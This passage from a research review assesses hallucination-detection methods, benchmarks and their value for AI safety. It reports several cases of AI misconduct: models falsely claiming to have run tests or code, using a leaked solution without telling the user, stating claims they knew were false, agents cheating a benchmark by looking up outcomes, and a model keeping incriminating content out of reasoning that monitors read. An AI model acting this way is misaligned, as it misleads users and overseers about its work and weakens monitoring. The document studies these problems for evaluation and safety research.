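| Yang and colleagues (HCPD) | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.02 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.91 | −0.20 |

Averages over several datasets also conflict. Under the LLM judge in *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy leads 0.760 to 0.725 without solved examples in the prompt but trails 0.773 to 0.784 with them. With Mistral-7B, it leads clearly in both cases. In OpenHalDet, it trails with every model, scoring 0.625 against 0.760 with Llama-3.1-8B.

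The most obvious difference is that *The Illusion of Progress* used ten samples and OpenHalDet used five. Fewer samples give a cruder estimate of entropy, but this can't be the main cause. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.92 on TriviaQA with the same five samples, so they contained plenty of information. SelfCheckGPT compares the samples with the answer being tested, whereas semantic entropy measures only how much the samples differ from one another. Lexical similarity, SAR and EigenScore also measure only how much the samples differ, and scored between 0.73 and 0.76.

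The way Li and colleagues weight the samples may also lower semantic entropy's score. They weight each sample by the probability of its whole text, which falls steeply with length. A few extra words can lower the log-probability by 5, which gives the shorter sample about 150 times the weight of the longer one. A single short sample can then outweigh all the others and push the entropy towards zero even when the samples disagree. This would explain why semantic entropy scored only 0.51 on mathematics, where answers are long, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 with the same samples. Li and colleagues did not try other weightings, so the explanation remains a guess.

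The multiple-choice datasets explain little of the gap. Two of OpenHalDet's eight question-answering sets are multiple choice, where an answer may be a single letter and grouping answers by meaning makes little sense. Without those two, the gap shrinks from 13.5 to 12.8 points. The effects of other differences, such as the entailment model and the treatment of refusals, are harder to measure.

The prompt can change how detection methods rank, even within one study. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised perplexity's average score with Llama by 0.059, but semantic entropy's by only 0.013. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in a wordy answer have little to do with the fact in question. The examples taught the model to answer briefly, which probably removed much of that noise.

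Both methods help predict whether an answer is correct in all of these set-ups, but the ranking of the two does not meet the test for a lasting finding. Beating only one of them is therefore weak evidence that a new detector is an improvement.

### Are uncertainty methods just clustering?

In a position paper at ICML 2026, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind EigenScore) argue that the mainstream uncertainty methods are a form of unsupervised clustering, which sorts items into groups without labels. Such methods can measure how consistent a model's outputs are, but not whether they are true.

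For semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, the description is almost literal. It also fits graph-based methods, which treat each sampled answer as a point and link it to similar answers. One of them takes the eigenvalues λ of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the strengths of the links, and computes

$$U = \sum_k \max(0,\ 1 - \lambda_k)$$

Suppose ten answers form three groups, with identical meanings within each group and no similarity between groups. Then three eigenvalues are 0 and the other seven are 1, so *U* = 3, the number of distinct meanings. Computing *U* doesn't require assigning any answer to a group.

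The argument is weakest for P(True), where the model judges an answer it has already given. Chen and colleagues say that P(True) tests whether the answer falls in a high-confidence region of the model's internal representations. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one model's activations, in which answers with high and low P(True) form separate clusters. But the model computes P(True) from its activations, so we should expect some separation whether its judgements are good or bad. P(True) can also differ from agreement among samples, since a model can give the same answer ten times and still rate it as probably false.

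Chen and colleagues also compared which questions three methods flag as most uncertain, using Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of science questions. They measured the overlap between pairs of methods with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of questions that both methods flag by the number that at least one flags. When each method flagged its top 10%, the overlap was between 0.080 and 0.224, compared with 0.053 for two random selections. At 30%, it was between 0.229 and 0.404, compared with 0.176. The methods therefore agree more than chance, but not by much. If semantic entropy and P(True) each flagged 100 of 1,000 questions, an index of 0.080 would mean that they shared about 15, compared with 10 by chance.

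Chen and colleagues take the limited overlap in the questions the methods flag as a sign that the scores are arbitrary. It also counts against their claim that the methods all measure the same thing, since such methods should flag more of the same questions. If each method catches errors that the others miss, combining them could help. Results from one model on one dataset aren't enough to show which interpretation is right.

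The position paper's argument excludes perplexity and trained probes. The paper dismisses perplexity as performing poorly on free-form answers, but in OpenHalDet, perplexity beats semantic entropy on question answering with all four models.

OpenHalDet's separate scores for TruthfulQA and TriviaQA provide a better test of the paper's main conclusion. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which a model may have learned from its training text and may repeat with confidence. TriviaQA's questions are far less likely to elicit such errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models.

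| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71–0.79 | 0.54–0.60 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.76–0.88 | 0.55–0.60 |
| SAPLMA | 0.83–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy is close to guessing on TruthfulQA, as the position paper would predict. Self-evaluation, which is similar to P(True), does no better. Chen and colleagues argue poorly for their claim about P(True), but they may be right in practice, because a model that believes a misconception will also approve it on review. SAPLMA's performance drops much less. It may be detecting a sign of falsehood that doesn't show in the model's confidence, or it may have learned from its labelled examples which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

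### How common are confident errors?

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured how often models make confident errors on questions they can otherwise answer correctly. They tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again in different settings, and the model got some of them wrong. One prompt was written as if by a child who needed help with a school project. Another described two students preparing for a test and contained a few deliberate spelling mistakes.

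Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty about these wrong answers in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Models trained to follow instructions did worse. In the child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about the same share of the instruction-trained version's errors reached at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did no better than the 9-billion-parameter one.

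The child and student settings shared more of these confident errors than chance would explain. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27%, compared with 3.6% for random sets of errors of the same size.

The 10% to 40% range doesn't describe everyday use. It leaves out questions where the model has learned a wrong answer, which probably produce confident errors too. It also covers only errors that appeared after a change of prompt, and nobody knows how often users' own wording causes such errors. These errors may be easier to catch than learned ones, because the same model answers correctly when the prompt is plain. A detector that varied the prompt as well as the random seed might reveal the conflicting answers.

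A high AUROC can hide a large number of confident errors. Suppose a share *q* of the wrong answers look exactly as certain as right ones, and a detector ranks all the other errors perfectly. Its AUROC is then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

When *q* = 0.4, the AUROC is 0.80, which is good by the field's standards, even though the detector cannot detect two in five errors.

### Questions with several answers or several readings

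Confident errors make a model look more reliable than it is, while questions with several right answers can make it look less reliable. *Why Don't You Know?* separates the two problems with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another asks for any one of several right answers, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third lacks a necessary detail, so only a request for clarification counts as right. GPT-5 rewrote the questions, and people checked and corrected them.

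The table gives prediction–rejection ratios for five of the 16 methods, averaged over five models. Semantic density combines token probabilities with similarity in meaning.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
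| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Whole-answer probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |

All 16 methods did worse in every setting that went beyond questions with one right answer. When a question has *N* equally good answers, a well-informed model may give each a probability of 1/*N*, so its entropy is ln *N*. A model that knows eight desert animals and one that is guessing among eight names would both have an entropy of ln 8, so the method would rate the first as uncertain as the second.

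Ambiguous questions cause the reverse error. The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one reading and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. This also matters for the standard tests, because TriviaQA and Natural Questions both contain ambiguous questions.

*Why Don't You Know?* also cites a 2026 paper by Tomov and colleagues, who found that uncertainty methods can perform almost randomly on ambiguous questions and gave a theoretical explanation. The drop in the table is smaller, with semantic entropy keeping about 70% of its score when all three types are combined. Both groups found the problem but differ on its size, which may depend on how ambiguous the questions are. The ranking of methods also changes, since semantic density scores highest on questions with one right answer but lower than semantic entropy in all the other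 settings.

### Confidence that breaks the rules of probability

A detector only needs to rank answers, but people often want to read its scores as probabilities. Matta and colleagues tested whether the scores follow the rules of probability. The confidences in competing answers to the same question should add up to 1, but the model's stated confidences missed that total by 5.1 on average. The model gave each answer a confidence near 1 when asked about it separately, so the confidences in several incompatible answers added up to about 6.

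Agreement among samples always meets this rule, because the shares of the samples add up to 1. It does worse on another rule, which concerns two-step questions. Answering "In which country was the author of *Dracula* born?" requires knowing where Bram Stoker was born and also that he wrote *Dracula*. Confidence should therefore never be higher for this question than for "In which country was Bram Stoker born?" But when confidence was measured by agreement among 16 samples, it was higher for the two-step question in 31% of the question pairs.

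Matta and colleagues suggest that the model's beliefs may be incoherent, or that its samples may not reflect its beliefs. Sampling error is a third possible cause. Suppose a perfectly coherent model has a true confidence of 0.6 in the longer question and 0.7 in the shorter one. With only 16 samples for each, the longer question will still get the higher estimate about a fifth of the time. The 31% therefore overstates how incoherent the model is, perhaps by a lot. Paraphrasing a question changed the confidence by 0.16 on average, which is separate evidence of instability, although sampling error contributes to that figure too.

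The main experiment used a single model. Matta and colleagues repeated it on nine others with 200 questions per task and found that larger models were less sensitive to rewording but not clearly more coherent in other respects.

### Modest signals and negative results

A signal for detecting hallucinations can be useful even if it is flawed. In Matta and colleagues' comparison, agreement among samples had the best AUROC even though it broke a basic rule of probability. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and 10 of its 30 errors are confident. If a detector flags the other 20 errors and 10 correct answers, 60 of the 70 unflagged answers are correct. Accuracy rises from 70% to 86% on the answers that remain, even though the detector misses every confident error.

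Chen and colleagues anticipate this defence and reply that the errors that get through are the stable, confident ones, and that these are the most dangerous in fields such as medicine. In the example, all ten remaining errors are of that kind, and a user who knows the answers have passed a check may trust them more than before. Whether the detector helps overall depends on what people do with the answers that pass. It saves work if someone checks them anyway, but 86% accuracy may be too low if someone writes a prescription from them without checking.

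Another defence is that uncertainty methods were meant to measure a model's beliefs. If a model firmly believes something false, an accurate measure should report high confidence, and the fault lies with the model. Chen and colleagues accept that this is useful for studying models, but point out that researchers score their detectors against correct answers. Using AUROC in this way makes truth the target. Farquhar and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by claiming to detect only confabulations, the errors that change from one sample to the next. That narrower claim has held up better than the broad claim to detect hallucinations.

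Negative results can also last, and they should meet the same test as positive ones. The finding that ROUGE-L labels distort comparisons passes, because two separate groups reached it and many later papers use LLM judges instead. The finding that uncertainty methods miss consistent errors also passes, because Simhi and colleagues' experiments and the TruthfulQA scores in OpenHalDet support it. Researchers need a different source of information to catch such errors, since another formula for agreement among samples won't. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's claim that no detector works on RAGTruth fails, because probes from two other groups scored well on that dataset.

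## How much does this work help AI safety?

A detector that misses confident errors can still prevent harm if someone acts on its score. A medical chatbot could decline to state a dose when the score is high, a law firm could have a lawyer check flagged citations first, and a search assistant could show a warning with a doubtful answer. The main argument that hallucination detection matters for safety is that these uses can keep people from being hurt by relying on a wrong dose or an invented precedent.

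Documented uses of uncertainty methods in widely used products are hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a related component, a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons for longer. OpenAI trains the router partly on measured correctness, but it chooses a model before there is an answer to check, based on features such as the question's complexity and the tools it needs.

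The cost of monitoring doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all of the model's tool use in products outside OpenAI, at a "significant compute cost". This monitoring is designed to detect misaligned behaviour, such as working around a restriction, rather than doubtful facts.

Accuracy is a more likely obstacle. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues attached a probe to Llama-3.3-70B and made the model abstain from answering SimpleQA's short factual questions as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct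 answers. Obeso and colleagues call that trade-off impractical.

Uncertainty methods also need settings that a hospital or law firm would struggle to choose. Chen and colleagues note that the scores depend on the number of samples, the temperature and the rule for grouping answers, and that the best values are unknown in deployment. They recommend training models to express uncertainty and checking individual facts against outside sources.

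### What a small gain is worth

SimpleQA is unusually hard, and models make far fewer errors in everyday use. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses had at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 11.6% for the fast version of GPT-5 and 4.8% for the version that reasons first.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 500 of them, or 5%, are wrong. Assume that a detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with the same spread, whose means are *d* standard deviations apart. Then

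$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{share of errors caught} = 1 - \Phi(1.645 - d)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 is the threshold that flags 5% of the right answers. An AUROC of 0.80 means that *d* is 1.19, so the detector catches 32% of the errors.

| AUROC | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are errors | Error rate among unflagged answers |
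|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 162 | 475 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 0.82 | 181 | 475 | 28% | 3.4% |
| 0.90 | 283 | 475 | 37% | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 376 | 475 | 44% | 1.4% |

When a detector's AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.82, a typical published gain, it catches 19 more errors but still misses 319. If a person needs five minutes to check a flagged answer, finding each error takes about 20 minutes with the first detector and 18 with the second. Both are much better than checking 637 answers at random, which would find only about 32 errors. So the existing detectors have some value, but the latest small improvement adds little.

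Real scores aren't exactly normally distributed, but the approximation is reasonable. The best probe that Obeso and colleagues tested on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.905. From that, the approximation predicts that the probe will catch 72% of hallucinations at a 10% false-alarm rate, which matches what they measured. For semantic entropy it predicts 31%, and they measured 39%.

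The calculation also shows that detectors become less useful as models improve. If only 100 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, the detector with an AUROC of 0.80 catches 32 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so only about one in 16 flagged answers is wrong.

### Harder problems that the standard test leaves out

People now use AI systems in many situations that the standard test doesn't cover.

| Open problem | What makes it different |
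|---|---|
| Long answers | True and false claims are mixed, so the detector has to find the false ones |
| Agents that use tools | Many false claims concern what the agent did, such as "all tests pass" |
| Models with search | An answer can be wrong because the model misread a source or found a bad one |
| The strongest closed models | Outsiders can't read the activations |
| Statements a model knows to be false | The model may not be uncertain at all |

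### Long answers from larger models

Obeso and colleagues departed from the field's usual pattern by studying answers of several paragraphs, using models with up to 70 billion parameters and building their own training data. They started with 2,280 prompts from LongFact, a set of requests for detailed factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, including some about court cases and some that call for citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, citations and other entities in the models' answers and searched the web for evidence for each.

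They used these labels to train a probe that gives every token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. The simpler version of the probe is linear and leaves the answering model unchanged. The stronger version also trains small additions to the model's layers, a technique called LoRA. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The probes' training data included nothing from MATH or from HealthBench, which contains medical questions.

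| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes' lead over semantic entropy on long answers is many times larger than the usual gain on trivia, though the probes, unlike semantic entropy, learned from labelled examples. Obeso and colleagues also tested whether progress on short answers carries over to long ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. On short answers, probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on short ones by less than 0.05. Researchers who want detectors for long answers therefore need long answers to train on.

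The labels limit how far anyone can trust these scores. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The method can also miss a false statement that connects two real entities, such as a claim that Marie Curie discovered penicillin, because it looks for invented entities.

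False alarms are a bigger problem in long answers. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, an answer with 20 correct entities would contain two false alarms on average. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one would be 88%. Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes aren't reliable enough for production.

They released their data, and later researchers have worked on the same problem. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also scores individual tokens in long text but replaces the linear probe with a nonlinear network. This is another detector for an existing task, but the task is much closer to how people use language models.

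### Agents, search and closed models

Developers already measure false reports by agents. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty and counted misleading final reports, such as those claiming that the model had run tests when it hadn't. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, where the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI warns that the coding results don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

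Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, covers similar behaviour. Anthropic had other models run about 4,100 investigations of each model it tested. Among other things, the investigations checked for false claims to have finished a task and for "input hallucination", in which a model misreports the contents of a file, a tool's output or a user's message. Mythos 5.1 did both less often than earlier models.

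These tests compare models, and neither evaluates a detector that could flag a particular false report. Such a detector might not need to measure uncertainty. If an agent reports that all tests passed but its log contains no test run, a program can find the contradiction. A trivia answer from memory has no such record to check it against. Harder cases remain, such as an agent that runs the wrong test by mistake and reports that it ran the right one.

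Search also changes the problem, because a model can look up facts it doesn't remember. A detector then needs to check whether the retrieved text supports the answer and whether the source is right. The standard test measures a model's uncertainty when it answers from memory, which covers only part of this.

Outsiders can check a closed model for hallucinations by drawing repeated samples or by having an open model read the finished text. Obeso and colleagues found that the second approach works fairly well among open models. A probe trained on one model's answers usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when tested on another's. But all their probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model lacks the knowledge to check it. This would be a serious weakness when checking the strongest closed models.

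### Ignorance and dishonesty

A model can make a false statement out of ignorance, because it has the fact wrong, or out of dishonesty, by contradicting what it would otherwise answer. Short-answer datasets don't distinguish the two, because their labels only record whether the answer is correct.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures dishonesty separately from inaccuracy. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples has a statement with a known truth value, neutral questions to establish the model's belief, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to contradict that belief. A language model converts the responses to a common form, and a program compares them. The pressured response counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and the model is inaccurate if its belief contradicts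 the truth. Evasive answers count as neither honest nor lies.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, lists six types of prompt that apply this pressure, including requests for invented statistics, drafts that already contain falsehoods and chances to stand by an earlier false claim.

Among ten leading models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. Results based on human labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of 150 examples. The benchmark assumes without checking that each scenario involves an intent to mislead, so some of the "lies" may be closer to following an instruction to write persuasive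 text.

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show that one of the two problems can improve while the other gets worse. The model misreported its inputs less often than its predecessors, but its MASK honesty rate was lower than that of any Claude model released since Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the lower rate to system prompts with instructions to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claim as false but complied because it rated the harm as low.

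Uncertainty methods would probably miss such a lie. A model that follows an instruction to deny the moon landing will deny it in every sample, so its semantic entropy will be close to zero. Asking the model about the claim again in a neutral setting could reveal the lie, which is essentially how MASK finds a model's belief. P(True) could also reveal it, but only if the question didn't include the prompt that caused the lie.

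Whether a hallucination probe can also detect lies depends on what it has learned. A probe trained on a model's own mistakes may learn to detect missing knowledge, which a lie doesn't involve. Azaria and Mitchell's original probe is more promising because its training data included deliberately false statements, which a model could often recognise as false. Still, recognising a false statement while reading it is different from deliberately generating one.

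Other researchers train probes on deception directly. In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested such probes on Llama-3.3-70B in scenarios that included concealed insider trading. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of at least 0.96, but Apollo judged them insufficient as a robust defence. There is much less evidence on whether a probe trained on ordinary hallucinations would do as well.

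Anthropic also uses a tool that translates activations into plain-language descriptions. In one conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported, "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run code. According to the tool's description of the activations at that point, the model "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic chose this example from conversations that its monitoring had already flagged, so the example shows that activations can contain such information, but not how reliably the tool finds it.

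False confidence falls between ignorance and dishonesty. A model may not know whether its answer is true, but its tone misrepresents its uncertainty. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Uncertainty methods suit this problem well because a developer can compare the confidence a model expresses with the confidence measured from its samples or activations.

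Some dishonesty involves no false statement. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks in which the solution was already in the files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user. A hallucination detector wouldn't flag this omission, and MASK leaves it out too, because MASK counts only explicit falsehoods.

Work on probes may still help AI safety indirectly. Safety monitors often read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. OpenAI concludes that developers also need auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning. Researchers who train hallucination probes gain experience with one possible method, though a better AUROC on TriviaQA doesn't show that it works on a model that is concealing information.

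### Reducing hallucination at the source

Developers can also try to make models hallucinate less, leaving fewer errors to detect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why hallucinations arise and persist. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model can do the second task by checking whether it assigns the statement a high enough probability. If it judges poorly, it must also write some false statements:

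$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misjudgement rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of plausible errors. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the fraction is small. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and pretraining tends to keep it small. Facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to judge unless the training text states them often. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

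This result doesn't make hallucinations inevitable, because a system could answer only the questions in a database and otherwise say "I don't know". The second part of the argument is about why later training doesn't teach models to say this more often. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

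They propose that each question state a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should abstain.

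The mathematics is sound under its assumptions, and the incentive to guess is clear. But Kalai and colleagues did not train a model with different scoring, so they can't say how much hallucination the usual scoring causes. Their proposed confidence targets also don't help with confident errors, since a model that assigns high confidence to a false answer will give it even when the target is high.

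Research on uncertainty would still be useful under the proposal, because a model can follow the rule only if it can estimate its own chance of being right. Uncertainty methods try to estimate that chance from outside the model. Developers could use those estimates in training, which would leave fewer hallucinations for a separate detector to find.

### How often current models hallucinate

The best models are now far better at abstaining than those of a year ago. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, even though Artificial Analysis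 has since removed questions that had become too easy.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the number of questions a model answers incorrectly divided by the number it doesn't answer correctly. A model that abstains whenever it doesn't know has a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The shares in the table below follow from these figures, with partial answers counted as abstentions.

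| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 7% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but on the rest it gives a wrong answer about two thirds of the time instead of declining. The questions are deliberately difficult, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday error rates. A low hallucination rate also isn't enough to make a model useful, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about 1 billion parameters.

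Artificial Analysis also counts hallucinations in longer professional work. Its version of a legal benchmark has 120 private tasks, and graders check each finished document against its sources. A document that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

### The objection that this is ordinary progress

If models hallucinate less as they become more capable, safety researchers might do better to work on something else. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about safety benchmarks in general. The title refers to presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety.

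To test for it, they ran many models on capability benchmarks and combined the results into one score per model, using the direction along which the models differed most. That direction explained about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, treating anything below 0.40 as low. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common measures of how well models meet human preferences, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with the capability score. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

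The objection is partly right for hallucination. In the MASK results, accuracy rose strongly with training compute. Uncertainty methods also seem to work better with better models, since GPT-4.1's stated confidence was far more informative than that of two small models. Companies have commercial reasons to make their products more accurate, so much of this progress would happen without safety researchers.

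But the correlation test compares models, while a detection paper usually compares methods on the same model. A better probe for Llama-3.3-70B doesn't make the model more capable. To apply the test to detectors, researchers would need to run the same detector on many models and see whether its AUROC rises with the models' capability. If it did, much of the improvement would come from new models, without any new detection method.

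How often a model abstains is also partly separate from its capability. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but has a hallucination rate about six times as high, and the tiny MiniCPM5-1B has a very low rate. A developer can therefore make a model guess more or less often without changing its factual knowledge.

A benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure something that protects people. The correlation mainly shows where extra research is likely to matter less, because ordinary development already improves scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good.

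The case for more safety research is stronger for dishonesty, where more compute didn't improve results on MASK. Developers are also working on dishonesty, with mixed success. GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its coding work a quarter as often as its predecessor, while Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to state claims it recognised as false.

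## Would better benchmarks change what gets built?

Short-answer datasets leave out most of the harder problems, such as detecting errors in long answers and recognizing when a model has misread a source. Several teams have built new benchmarks that each fix a different fault in the standard test.

### Errors that models make on their own

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) lists seven properties that a detection benchmark should have. It should use long source texts and hallucinations that models produced without being told to, and people should verify the test labels. The training labels should contain realistic mistakes, because users rarely have labels without errors. The benchmark should also cover several models and fields, and include both claims that contradict the source and claims that don't appear in it.

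None of the 23 earlier benchmarks they examined has all seven properties, but their own table shows that RAGTruth has six and lacks only the flawed training labels.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TRIVIA+, tests whether a model's answers are supported by the source text it was given. The questions and source texts come from five existing datasets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and three models answered the questions. To avoid paying people to check thousands of correct answers, Chen and colleagues kept only questions where the largest model's answer shared almost no words with the reference answer. Annotators then labelled the answers sentence by sentence, with up to six votes each. The source texts average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for RAGTruth's question-answering task.

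Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier on each of three datasets. It reached an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers to order, but only 67.1% on RAGTruth's question-answering task and 66.3% on TRIVIA+. (The paper gives the range for natural errors as 66% to 69%, but the 69% belongs to an untrained LLM judge.)

Part of the gap comes from how common hallucinations are in each dataset. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 67% on HaluEval, where half the answers are false, and 52% on TRIVIA+, where 35% are. The trained classifier beats that detector by 33 points on HaluEval but only 14 on TRIVIA+, so natural errors are still much harder to detect.

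TRIVIA+ also reveals failures that don't show up on shorter texts. The classifier's F1 score fell from 72.5% on source texts under 1,000 characters to 50.4% on those over 5,000. The untrained judge's score fell less, from 71.2% to 62.1%.

The benchmark also helps measure a risk that Santilli and colleagues had only warned about, which is that a language model used as a detector may share errors with the one that labels the answers. An LLM judge shown three solved examples scored 69.2% against human labels and 92.9% against labels from another LLM judge. This is close to a worst case, because the two judges apparently used the same model and nearly the same prompt. SelfCheckGPT, which works differently, rose less, from 67.5% against the human labels to 76.3% against the LLM judge's labels.

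### Questions whose true uncertainty is known

We can check whether a trivia answer is right, but we don't know how uncertain the model should have been about it. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by simulating worlds where they can calculate the correct probability exactly. The model reads a memo about a paper under review, a company with debts or an AI system that may be leaking a secret, and gives the probability of an outcome. A fixed rule decides the outcome from a set of facts, but the memo reveals only some of them.

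Suppose a paper is accepted if it has at least two of three things: sound methods, a new idea and a sympathetic reviewer. The memo says that the methods are sound and the idea is old. If 60% of reviewers are sympathetic, the correct probability is exactly 0.6. The benchmark compares this true probability *p* with the model's answer *q* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

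An answer of 0.7 scores 0.02 and an answer of 0.9 scores 0.31, where 0 is perfect. An ordinary test would score both answers against only the one outcome, so 0.9 would look better if the paper happened to be accepted.

The method also detects some cheating. Agents that looked up the recorded outcomes predicted them perfectly, but when Dai and colleagues scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, the agents did worse than an honest forecaster could have.

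ProbabilityBench is useful for checking whether a model's stated probabilities are right, but it covers only yes-or-no outcomes that the model predicts after seeing labelled examples. It doesn't test whether a detector can notice when a model misremembers a fact. For example, when a model is sure of the wrong capital city, no hidden chance event could have made its answer right.

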